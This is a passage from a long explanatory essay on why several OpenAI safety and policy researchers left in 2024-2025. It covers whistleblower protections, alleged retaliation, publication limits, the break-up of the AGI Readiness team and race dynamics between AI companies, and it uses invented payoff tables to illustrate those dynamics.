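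American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. An accountant who tells regulators that her employer has falsified its books has some legal protection if she is then fired. But in June 2024, no federal law specified how thoroughly a developer had to test a powerful model or when it had to hold one back. An employee could be right that the testing was dangerously inadequate and still have nothing illegal to report. The risks the signers feared "weren't illegal yet", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

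Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo and ten others from OpenAI without charge, made the same point in the New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. He had earlier advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Lessig called employees "an important line of safety defence" and warned that companies would lose it if staff could not speak without retribution.

One solution is to regulate AI itself. If the law required certain tests, skipping them would be illegal, and an employee who reported it could use ordinary whistleblower protections. Mowshowitz counted this as a benefit of regulation even where the rules are hard to enforce. But such rules would not help with a danger that legislators had failed to foresee, and an insider may well be the first to notice one.

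### How real was the fear of retaliation?

Kokotajlo said that current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. Only four did so, at a company that had about 770 employees the previous November. That number is hard to interpret, because people who fear retaliation may not sign even anonymously.

In one case that was already public, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, earlier that year. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board, and that when OpenAI later fired him, he was told the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

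OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts first. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If his version is right, the company punished him for going to its own board, the most discreet of the audiences the Right to Warn signers had in mind.

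Companies also have milder ways to pressure critics. Hilton noted that OpenAI's joining agreements had once put people's vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing that term, but the company could still fire people and sue them for damages. It also kept control over sales of equity. In at least two sales, it let current employees sell up to $10 million worth and former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. The lower limit applied to all former employees, not just critics, but it shows how much power the company kept over people who had left.

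Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described pressure that doesn't come from a contract. She said a company might be less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or make life harder for their colleagues. She thought this informal pressure was among the biggest deterrents to criticism. She had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and as far as she could recall, the threat of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions.

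Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but consistent with either account.

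In 2024 the worries about retaliation were mainly about speaking out, and nobody had given them as a reason for leaving. Krueger's list of concerns does not include retaliation, and Kokotajlo had resigned before he refused to sign the exit papers. Fear of retaliation better explains why some people stayed anonymous, or gave so few details, than why they left.

### The dispute over confidential information

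The request about confidential information drew the sharpest objection. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that publishing a leading laboratory's secrets could itself be dangerous. He also expected the protection to backfire, because product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might later expose a launch.

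Amanda Askell, who worked at the rival company Anthropic, doubted that last point. She said colleagues had brought her into discussions about launches knowing that she might delay them, because they wanted to hear about serious problems and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people can object to a launch and keep their colleagues' trust. But she was describing objections made inside a company, while Achiam was mainly worried about disclosures outside it.

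The wording of the request supports Achiam more than the signers may have intended. They accepted that people should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a proper anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. Since they believed no adequate process existed in June 2024, that freedom would have applied immediately.

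Saunders and Ziegler defended the request as a way to get companies to build such a process, because a company that dislikes public disclosures would have a strong reason to set up a channel that employees trust. Mowshowitz agreed that companies probably wouldn't act without such pressure, but thought the request went too far. He found it much easier to support a narrower promise not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. The narrower promise seems stronger, because a company could still remove someone who had broken a confidence but couldn't ruin them.

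### OpenAI's reply and the law since then

Replying for OpenAI, Lindsey Held cited the company's anonymous hotline among other "avenues for employees to express their concerns". A hotline could meet part of the signers' request for an anonymous process, but they had also asked that the process reach regulators and an independent organisation, and let employees check its anonymity for themselves. Held did not say who received the hotline's reports or whether former employees could use it. Her reply therefore did not answer the main complaint, that staff could raise concerns only with the company they were concerned about.

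Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few startling allegations, but politicians took up the subject that summer. In July Senator Schatz (2024) and other senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In September Saunders (2024) told a Senate hearing that lawmakers who wanted insiders to come forward needed to provide "a clear point of contact" and legal protection.

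As of August 2026, federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers had been proposed but not enacted. In October three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). California has gone further with SB 53, a 2025 law that protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, even if the developer has broken no other law.

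## October 2024: Miles Brundage's case for working outside the industry

Miles Brundage, Krueger's manager, explained his exit far more fully than she or Kokotajlo had explained theirs. On 23 October 2024 he published a long question-and-answer essay, and one of the questions was why he was leaving. By then he could probably criticise the company without risking his equity.

Brundage described advising OpenAI's executives and board as "essentially my dream job". When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, he stayed up all night writing about what it might mean. He wrote that he was leaving because he wanted to influence AI's development from outside the industry, and gave three reasons for that.

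### Three reasons in no particular order

Brundage wrote that the opportunity costs of staying had become very high because he had no time to research several topics he thought important. He believed some of that work would do more good if he did it outside the industry. He also found it hard to publish on all of these topics while working for such a prominent company.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. It is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its staff every day, and he was sure that some bias had crept into his own analysis. He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial stake in them, so even a fair paper on regulating AI companies would carry less weight with OpenAI's name on it.

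Leaving OpenAI would probably improve Brundage's reputation for independence more than it would reduce his bias. He expected some readers to still think he was too sympathetic to industry because of his years there. Former employees who keep vested equity still have a financial interest in OpenAI, and Brundage did not mention whether he had kept his.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do to prepare for more powerful AI and where the gaps were. He thought he could do more from outside to help the rest of the world prepare.

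This last reason is the easiest to doubt, because a company that keeps building new systems will keep needing new advice. An adviser may have little left to contribute because the executives have acted on the advice or because they have ignored it. Brundage didn't say which had happened, though Obsolete quotes a commenter on X who concluded that the executives weren't listening.

Brundage declined to rank his three reasons, so the opportunity cost wasn't necessarily the main one, even though it came first in his essay. He wrote that the reasons were related and that each had played some role in his decision. All three therefore clearly count as stated reasons for leaving, unlike any single item on Krueger's list.

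### The same research inside and outside OpenAI

Brundage planned to work on six topics, including how fast AI is improving. An OpenAI employee who studies that question can see results from unreleased models and take a warning straight to the executives. An independent researcher sees less, but can publish sooner because the company doesn't review the paper first. An independent researcher is also easier to believe. A legislator who reads an OpenAI employee's paper may suspect the company of making its products sound more powerful than they are, and Brundage wrote that people often dismissed claims of urgency as hype when they came from industry.

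Credibility mattered more to Brundage in 2024 than it had a few years earlier. Back then, he had argued that forecasting AI wasn't necessarily the best use of people's time, because many policies would make sense whatever the exact timeline. He later decided that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they thought the situation was urgent, so someone had to explain convincingly why it was.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a report on AI progress would be worth 100 points if its writer had full access to a leading company's models, published every finding promptly and convinced every reader.

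| | Inside OpenAI | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the writer's information | 100% | 80% |
| Share of findings published in time to be useful | 50% | 100% |
| Weight that readers give the findings | 60% | 90% |
| Public value (the three figures multiplied, out of 100) | 30 | 72 |
| Value of private advice to executives | 25 | 8 |
| Total | 55 | 80 |

Leaving scores 25 points higher here, but fairly ordinary changes would reverse the result. Staying scores higher if an insider's private advice is worth more than 50 points, if the company lets the employee publish everything promptly (85 to 80), or if an outsider's information is only half as good as an insider's (55 to 53).

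Leaving was the better choice for Brundage only if he could do good work with public information, and if the credibility and freedom he would gain were worth more than his remaining influence on OpenAI's executives. He expected to lose some information about the newest systems, but he didn't think there was a large gap between what the laboratories had and what the public could use. He had also already given the executives much of his advice, which made the freedom to publish elsewhere relatively more valuable.

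His own essay contains a counterexample to his assumption about access. Staff at the leading companies had realised that a model could perform better if it did more computing while answering, but outside researchers had only recently begun to analyse seriously what this meant for policy, so insiders had a head start. A researcher who leaves keeps such knowledge, but it soon goes out of date.

Companies can narrow the gap if they want to. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was giving four outside organisations secure workspace on its premises. Its rules for these organisations cover publication and disclosure periods, so even outsiders may have to accept some limits on publishing in return for better access.

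Brundage's argument would hold even if OpenAI had behaved well. A careful company has good reason to review papers that journalists will treat as its official position, and readers will discount what its employees write about regulating it, however honest they are. An adviser has less left to tell executives who have followed all of his recommendations, but he would have about as little reason to stay if they had ignored them all. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about OpenAI's conduct from the fact that Brundage found the argument persuasive. Kokotajlo's reason for leaving, by contrast, depended on a judgement that the company could not be trusted.

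The calculation also leaves out some drawbacks of leaving. The founder of a new non-profit has to raise money and hire people, which takes time away from research. Brundage had never started one, and he asked his readers for help. More importantly, a senior researcher's exit can affect the colleagues who stay. If his team would have survived had he remained, the work it stopped doing counts against leaving, but if OpenAI would have broken it up anyway, staying was worth less than it appeared.

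### Limits on publication

Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage put it more mildly, writing that OpenAI had become so prominent, and that people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not easily publish on everything he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's approach to review, but he thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Still, he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much."

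That could mean that OpenAI had tightened its rules, that reviewers had become more cautious in applying them, or that Brundage wanted to publish more than before. He gave no example of a paper the company had blocked or delayed, so it isn't clear which.

Brundage had published on all six of his planned topics before and during his time at OpenAI, sometimes in the company's own blog posts and system cards, so the limits were not a ban on those subjects. He expected working outside the industry to change the angle he could take and how quickly he could share his findings.

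In another invented case, an employee writes a paper arguing for stricter controls on exports of AI chips. A lawyer and the press office each ask for a change, and the lobbyists want time to tell the company's partners. Each request is reasonable, but the paper comes out four months late, after the legislature has voted, and without its boldest recommendation. It has lost most of its value, even though nobody censored the employee.

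The publishing limits were therefore part of the opportunity cost of staying. Both the limits and his lack of time for research made Brundage's time at OpenAI less productive than the same time elsewhere. Calling his exit a protest against censorship would ignore his two other reasons and his view that some limits were fair.

Later evidence suggests the problem could go beyond delay. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, says OpenAI has become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economic researchers, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this. Those economists had once belonged to Brundage's team, but the allegations don't show that he had the same experience.

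### "Ready" and "on track"

Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, though it looks like an accusation out of context. Several news reports quoted the statement about readiness, including NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*.

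Brundage used "ready" to mean roughly able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI in a safe, secure and beneficial way. He thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single threshold. His team had been working instead on a scale of levels, on which a company could be ready for one level of capability but not the next.

Brundage distinguished between being ready now and being on track to be ready in time. A town with a half-built flood wall isn't ready for a flood, but it is on track if the builders will finish before the rains come. That depends on how fast they work, how high the water will rise and when the rain starts. Saying only that the wall is unfinished is therefore not a criticism of the builders.

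Brundage didn't say whether OpenAI was on track to be ready for AGI. He thought the answer depended on how AI companies' safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed their incentives, how AI capabilities advanced and how difficult safety turned out to be. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction.

Brundage hinted that he was worried. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He also wrote in the essay that dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the next few years at most. If he is right on both points, some of the gaps may still be open when those systems arrive.

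Kokotajlo had told his team almost the same thing in April, but he added that OpenAI was rushing forward regardless, which amounts to saying that it was not on track. Brundage did not make that charge. He also did not list OpenAI's lack of readiness among his reasons for leaving, and it would not have been a reason to leave OpenAI in particular, since he thought no leading laboratory was ready.

### His advice to join, and the end of his team

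In the same essay, Brundage called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and thought that in many or most cases they should do it. He found the company an exciting place for many kinds of work and was pleased that it was continuing to invest more in safety culture and processes.

His advice is consistent with his decision to leave because he thought whether it was better to work inside or outside depended on the job. He thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to benefit from being done outside OpenAI, though he wanted some people inside to push for good policies.

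Calling a job impactful also doesn't imply that the employer is well run. Brundage argued that culture mattered especially at AI companies because regulation determined so few of their decisions, leaving the rest to employees. That gives conscientious people a reason to join a good company, and perhaps an even better reason to join a careless one that they could still change.

His farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete published in full, was more urgent than the essay. He wrote that they had limited time to improve their culture and processes before having to manage incredibly powerful AI. He warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if its staff gave in to groupthink, and told them they had an obligation to speak up, even when it was hard.

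Some colleagues had told Brundage they were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns. He replied that people almost always overestimate how much doing so will hurt them. His view differs from that of the Right to Warn letter, whose signers feared retaliation, but he was mainly discussing objections made inside the company, and they wanted protection for raising concerns outside it. As a senior adviser with direct access to the board, he may also have found it easier to object than a junior employee would.

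In the same message, Brundage told staff that the AGI Readiness team would be split up. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, were moving under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist and a former chief economist at the US Department of Commerce. Everyone else would join other teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new group called Mission Alignment.

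TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which covers a later reorganisation, gives a case for spreading such people across teams. The argument is that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists in other teams sit next to the engineers. This works better for people who test models than for people who advise a board on whether the whole company is ready, because someone has to put the findings together.

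Moving people to new teams also doesn't ensure that they can continue their old work. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had let its members look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by August.

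Brundage did not name the break-up of his team as a reason for leaving, and he didn't say whether OpenAI decided on it before or after he resigned. The economists stopped being part of AGI Readiness shortly before his announcement, so at least some of the reorganisation came first. Meyer suggested that losing them may have finally prompted him to leave, but this is an inference.

### The readers of his drafts and OpenAI's offers

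Brundage thanked 29 people for comments on earlier versions of the essay. They included Sam Altman, strategy chief Jason Kwon, and Steven Adler, who left the following month. Some others worked outside OpenAI. Brundage said the views were his own.

Nobody has published the drafts, so it isn't known what Altman suggested or whether Brundage accepted it. The acknowledgement could refer to feedback as minor as a corrected date or as significant as a request to remove a criticism. Sending a draft to an employer is also an ordinary courtesy, and it lets the employer catch confidential information.

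OpenAI had also offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that this would not require review before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not yet accepted any of it, because it might compromise his independence or appear to. He planned to decide with his future colleagues.

Brundage had reasons to be polite. He was still an employee, his chief executive had seen the text, and the company was offering him money and access that he might have lost by publishing an openly hostile essay. He told his readers all of this, which counts in favour of his honesty, but he still had a conflict of interest.

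Brundage wrote that companies would not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, then added that this was not specifically about OpenAI. He may have meant exactly that, or he may have softened a harsher view. Similarly, the fact that he did not complain about Altman is weak evidence that he had no complaints.

The criticisms he did publish deserve more weight because he made them despite the same pressures. He wrote that OpenAI was not ready for AGI and that its limits on publication had become too much for him. He also argued against treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies, although Obsolete names Altman as a prominent supporter of that approach.

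OpenAI was as friendly about the departure as Brundage was. Its spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported his decision and that independent research would let him have an impact "on a wider scale". This closely matched his own explanation, and OpenAI had nothing to lose by agreeing that he could do more good elsewhere.

Brundage went on to co-found AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. It accepts credits from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). He had already accused OpenAI in March 2025 of "rewriting" the history of how it released an early language model, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025).

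## November 2024 to January 2025: Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler

Three researchers who had worked under Brundage left OpenAI within about five weeks of his departure. Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell wrote farewell messages to their colleagues and then published them. Steven Adler left in mid-November but did not announce it until January 2025, when he wrote directly to the public. Each wrote much less than Brundage, and only Campbell clearly tied her decision to leave to the end of the AGI Readiness team.

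### Ngo's unanswered questions

Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018 and came to OpenAI from Google DeepMind in 2021. On 13 November 2024 he posted his resignation on OpenAI's internal Slack and on X. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, but he described two things that had influenced him.

Ngo still had "a lot of unanswered questions" about what had happened over the previous twelve months. Because of them, he found it more difficult to trust that his work at OpenAI would do the world good in the long term. Those months included the board crisis, the end of the Superalignment team, the dispute over exit agreements and the plan to become a for-profit company. He didn't say which events he meant or what he wanted to know, and he had little need to, since his first readers had lived through that year with him. The board crisis is the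 most likely candidate because it began almost exactly a year earlier.

Ngo was unsure of the value of his own work. A governance researcher inside a company depends on its executives to use the research well. If he forecasts that a dangerous capability is two years away, they could prepare safeguards or speed up to get there first. It is hard to trust them to choose well if he doesn't understand why the board dismissed the chief executive or what changed when he came back. This uncertainty alone could have been enough to make Ngo leave, though he later called the leaders' untrustworthiness a significant factor.

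In his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Adler said that information at OpenAI had become more siloed over time, and that even while working on AGI readiness he sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming, when, and what they would be able to do.

Ngo's other difficulty was with OpenAI's original mission of making AGI go well, which he called "insanely ambitious". He thought the "making AGI" part was well on track. But he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, especially to preventing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

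He didn't define "robustly", but people in the field usually use it for work that does good under many assumptions about how AI will develop. Such work is hard to find. Testing models for dangerous capabilities looks useful, for example, but an easy test could reassure regulators more than it should. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, and the sales help pay for a more powerful model.

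Independent researchers face this problem as well as those at AI companies, because their papers can also backfire, so it doesn't by itself explain why Ngo would do better outside OpenAI. It makes more sense as a reason when combined with his unanswered questions, because someone who can't easily tell which work will help has more need to trust the people who decide how to use it.

Ngo was friendly towards OpenAI, saying he had "really enjoyed" his time there "despite all the ups and downs", according to Transformer. He also warned that the scale of what AGI might bring could amplify people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", which applies as much to the company's critics as to its staff. He ended by hoping his colleagues would be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission". One possible inference from the word "actually" is that people had used the mission to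 justify decisions that didn't serve it.

He wasn't immediately looking for another job and planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He was still working independently when he published a collection of 22 science fiction stories in December 2025, according to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*. He therefore probably didn't leave for a better offer from a rival.

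### Campbell and the loss of a team

Data Center Dynamics also reported that Ngo said he was following Brundage, which could mean that Brundage's exit influenced him or only that it came first. Campbell was much clearer, telling colleagues on Slack that "after Miles's departure and the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team" she believed she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively outside the company. She published the message on Substack days later.

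Campbell wrote that it broke her heart a little that she couldn't see a place for herself to continue "this kind of work internally". She meant research on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences). She called this policy research "neglected, slightly weird" and was glad that OpenAI had supported it. She therefore gave the loss of her team, and with it her research, as a reason for leaving.

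OpenAI hadn't dismissed Campbell, but Fortune noted that Brundage had not said where anyone except the economists would go. A new team might have had no use for her research. For instance, a team that has to test a model before a launch next month will probably have little time to study whether chatbots can suffer.

Brundage's exit and the reorganisation could push out a researcher who would otherwise have stayed, even if her opinion of OpenAI had not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates her present job at 10, the best job outside the company at 8, and a job on another team inside it at 6. She stays, but if the company closes her team, she leaves for the job she rated at 8.

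Departures can also compound, because each one leaves the remaining researchers with fewer co-authors and fewer allies in internal arguments. Campbell wrote that she was unsettled by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". She named only Brundage in her message, but by then Ngo had announced his resignation and Adler had left.

Campbell's reason for leaving had more to do with OpenAI than Brundage's, which was opportunity cost. He would have had a case for leaving even if OpenAI had done everything he wanted, whereas the company could have tried to keep Campbell by appointing a new head of AGI Readiness. But she wrote only that she couldn't see a place for *her* to do this research, so others may have found one.

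She had also been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year", though she granted that "change is inevitable with growth". Futurism said it was unclear which changes she meant and noted that the period went back to the board crisis. It also reported that she left because these changes troubled her, but she didn't make that link herself, so they are better counted as a concern than as a stated reason for leaving. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* placed her exit in a wave of resignations by employees who often cited a lack of investment in safety, but Campbell's message doesn't mention investment.

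One possible shift is OpenAI's growth into a product company. Adler recalled that when he joined, new staff learned that OpenAI was "not just a research lab" but also had a product arm. Perhaps halfway through his four years, a speaker at a safety off-site reversed the emphasis, saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. By his count, only about four of the 60 or 70 people in the room had joined before the company had a commercial business. If his dates are right, this change was well under way before the year that unsettled Campbell.

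### Four pieces of parting advice

Campbell ended her message with her "2¢", offered "at the risk of being presumptuous". She phrased none of it as criticism, and people leaving a job often urge colleagues to keep doing what they already do well, so the criticisms below are inferences.

Campbell began by asking her colleagues to remember that the mission "is not simply to 'build AGI'" and that there was still much to do to ensure AGI benefits humanity. This suggests that some staff had begun to treat building AGI as the whole job. Ngo had drawn nearly the same distinction about two weeks earlier. But both had worked under Brundage and may well have discussed it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

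Next she asked them to consider that "our current approach to safety might not be sufficient" for the much more capable AI that OpenAI's staff thought possible before 2030. The implied criticism is that OpenAI was planning as if its present methods would keep working. Similarly, Adler later said he felt that people at OpenAI were assuming, without having done the analysis to support it, that AI wouldn't advance too quickly to control. He acknowledged that they might be right and that the company might have a private analysis.

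Campbell also urged her colleagues to "try to say true things even if they are inconvenient or hard to face". This suggests that people were keeping quiet to avoid trouble ("inconvenient") and deceiving themselves ("hard to face"). She could have meant conversations inside the company, its public statements, or both. Brundage had warned the same colleagues about groupthink a month earlier. According to Adler, staff could once raise concerns anonymously with their teammates and see what others thought, but they lost that option as OpenAI grew. Some of the reticence may therefore have come from the company's size and secrecy rather than a lack of courage.

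Finally, she told them to "act with appropriate gravitas", because what they were building was "not just another tech product". She may have thought OpenAI was behaving too much like an ordinary technology company, perhaps in how it promoted its products or how quickly it launched them. This is the hardest of the four to read as a specific criticism, because she didn't indicate what conduct she had in mind.

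Campbell gave this advice in a warm message. She called it "a true privilege" to work with exceptional people and said she was grateful for what she had learned. She hoped that what had made the company special to her could be "strengthened rather than diminished", which suggests she thought it was at risk.

Campbell planned to take a break and talk to many people about gaps in AI safety and policy before committing to a new role. She wanted to explore questions including AI sentience and how much testing models can do to make AI safe. These were close to her subjects at OpenAI, which supports her account that she wanted to continue that research elsewhere.

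### Adler and the race between companies

Adler wrote his thread of 27 January 2025 for the public. He called his time at OpenAI "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and said he would miss many parts of it. He also wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development these days". When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would "even make it to that point".

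Adler called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. He argued that even if a laboratory truly wanted to develop AGI responsibly, its rivals could "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which pushed everyone to speed up. He called this "a really bad equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone, even if everyone would be better off changing together.

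Suppose two companies, North and South, finish training similar models on the same day. Each can test its model fully for six months or rush through the tests in one month. The customers are worth 100 points in total. If the companies launch together, they get 50 each, but if one launches first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each rushed launch also takes 10 points from each company in expected damage, since a serious accident would hurt the whole industry.

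| | South tests fully | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| North tests fully | 50 each | North 10, South 70 |
| North rushes | North 70, South 10 | 30 each |

South does better by rushing whether North tests fully (70 points instead of 50) or rushes (30 instead of 10). The same is true for North, so they both rush and get 30 points each, although they would have had 50 each if both had tested fully.

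If South is more conscientious and counts the harm from its own rushed launch as 25 points instead of 10, it still rushes, because rushing brings in 30 points of extra business whatever North does. It holds back only if it counts that harm as more than 30. A responsible company can therefore refuse to hurry, but it loses business and falls behind a less careful rival. Its managers may also persuade themselves that the world is safer with them in the lead.

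Adler had seen a smaller version of this at OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed a use of its models without a particular guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. A company can reason that dropping a guardrail adds little risk because customers could go to a competitor anyway, but if every company reasons this way, the guardrails gradually disappear.

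OpenAI's releases also showed signs of haste. Fortune's sources said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. On the day Adler posted his thread, investors were reacting to a strong and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nolan reported that Sam Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This shows that competition was changing OpenAI's schedule, though a company can release a model earlier without cutting its tests.

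The race argument can excuse too much, because any company can say that its rivals made it hurry, even one that helped start the race. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked a panel of skilled forecasters how different ways of launching the model might affect public reception, and it was particularly concerned about the effect on the wider AI race. Adler recalled a "pretty big schism" between staff who worried mainly about what people could do with GPT-4 and those who feared that releasing it would set off a race. More testing could reassure only the first group. OpenAI therefore knew that its launches could speed up its competitors.

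In the thread, Adler didn't blame OpenAI in particular. He hoped laboratories could be "candid about real safety regs needed to stop this". In the example above, a law that made both companies test fully would leave each with 50 points instead of 30, so both should welcome it. He later suggested a minimum testing period for the most advanced models, though he called the idea "far from a panacea". He worried, among other things, that a company might use a new model internally for sensitive work while the public waited for it.

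### Whether fear of the race made Adler leave

NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025) reported that Adler resigned because he was "terrified" of the pace of AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI #101*, described him as "not seeing enough hope to try from inside". In his thread, Adler gave no reason for leaving. He announced his exit more than two months after it happened and described his fears in the present tense, so his fear of the race is a concern he voiced afterwards.

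It may still have influenced him. Someone who thinks that even a responsible company will feel pressure to hurry has a good reason to work on rules for the whole industry, which may be easier from outside the company. But Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that he had already been "vaguely frightened" by the direction of progress when he first used a version of GPT-4 that could follow instructions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so he stayed for at least another year and a half. Unless his fear grew sharply in 2024, something else probably affected when he left.

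The end of AGI Readiness is an obvious possible reason for his departure, since he left about three weeks after Brundage and had been on the same team as Campbell. But he didn't mention the reorganisation in his thread, so this motive is also only inferred.

His plans were as open as Campbell's. He was enjoying a break and asked readers which ideas in AI safety and policy they thought most important and neglected. He was especially interested in ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals, ways to detect a system secretly working against its developers, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The first two are closer to technical safety than to governance.

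## How far the stated reasons agree

No reason for leaving appears in more than two of the six original statements. Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo both cited a loss of trust, and Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell both wrote that OpenAI no longer had room for the work they wanted to do. The six agreed more widely about their worries, but many people who stayed at OpenAI had similar ones.

### The six statements side by side

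The table covers what each person wrote when they left or, in Steven Adler's case, when he announced his departure. For Kokotajlo, that means his profile line and farewell email of April 2024, not what he later told reporters. The table separates stated reasons from concerns, and "disclaimed" means the person ruled the point out in writing.

| Person | Distrust of the company or its leaders | Accountability, transparency and freedom to object | Too little room for the desired work | Independence from industry | Loss of colleagues or team | Race between companies |
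|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Reason | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Krueger | Concern | Concern | Absent | Absent | Disclaimed | Absent |
| Brundage | Disclaimed | Concern | Reason | Reason | Absent | Concern |
| Ngo | Reason | Concern | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Campbell | Concern | Concern | Reason | Absent | Reason | Absent |
| Adler | Absent | Concern | Absent | Absent | Absent | Concern |

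Only six of the table's 36 cells contain reasons for leaving. Five people raised concerns about accountability, transparency or freedom to object, but none gave these as a reason for leaving. Their concerns also varied. Gretchen Krueger listed weaknesses in how OpenAI ran itself, Brundage warned his colleagues about groupthink, and Adler wanted every AI company to be candid about the regulation it needed.

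Ngo's entry under distrust is the most debatable. He wrote that his unanswered questions made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world, which isn't the same as calling OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. It still counts as a reason because the questions were about the company's past year and he raised them while explaining his decision. The same sentence also counts as a concern about transparency, since nobody had answered the questions to his satisfaction. His other reason, the difficulty of making AGI go well, doesn't fit any column. It isn't a complaint about room for his research, because more time or a bigger team would not have removed the difficulty.

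Krueger's entry for distrust is based on her endorsement of Jan Leike's concerns, because she never wrote that she distrusted anyone. If those concerns are read as a complaint about priorities rather than trust, her entry would change to "absent". She said Leike's and Ilya Sutskever's departures didn't influence her decision, but she didn't mention Kokotajlo, who had left the month before.

Brundage's "disclaimed" means only that he declined to single OpenAI out, not that he vouched for it. His entry under the race between companies comes from a passage on why they cut corners. He explained that nobody can easily verify how safe a rival's systems are, so people assume that others will cut corners to gain an advantage. Adler made much the same argument three months later. As a partial remedy, Brundage suggested finding ways for companies to prove their systems safe without giving away valuable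 secrets.

Kokotajlo's row would show concerns under both the race and accountability if it included June 2024. By then he had accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" and helped to organise the Right to Warn letter. In his April email, he complained of "rushing" but didn't mention rivals.

### Did all six call OpenAI unsafe?

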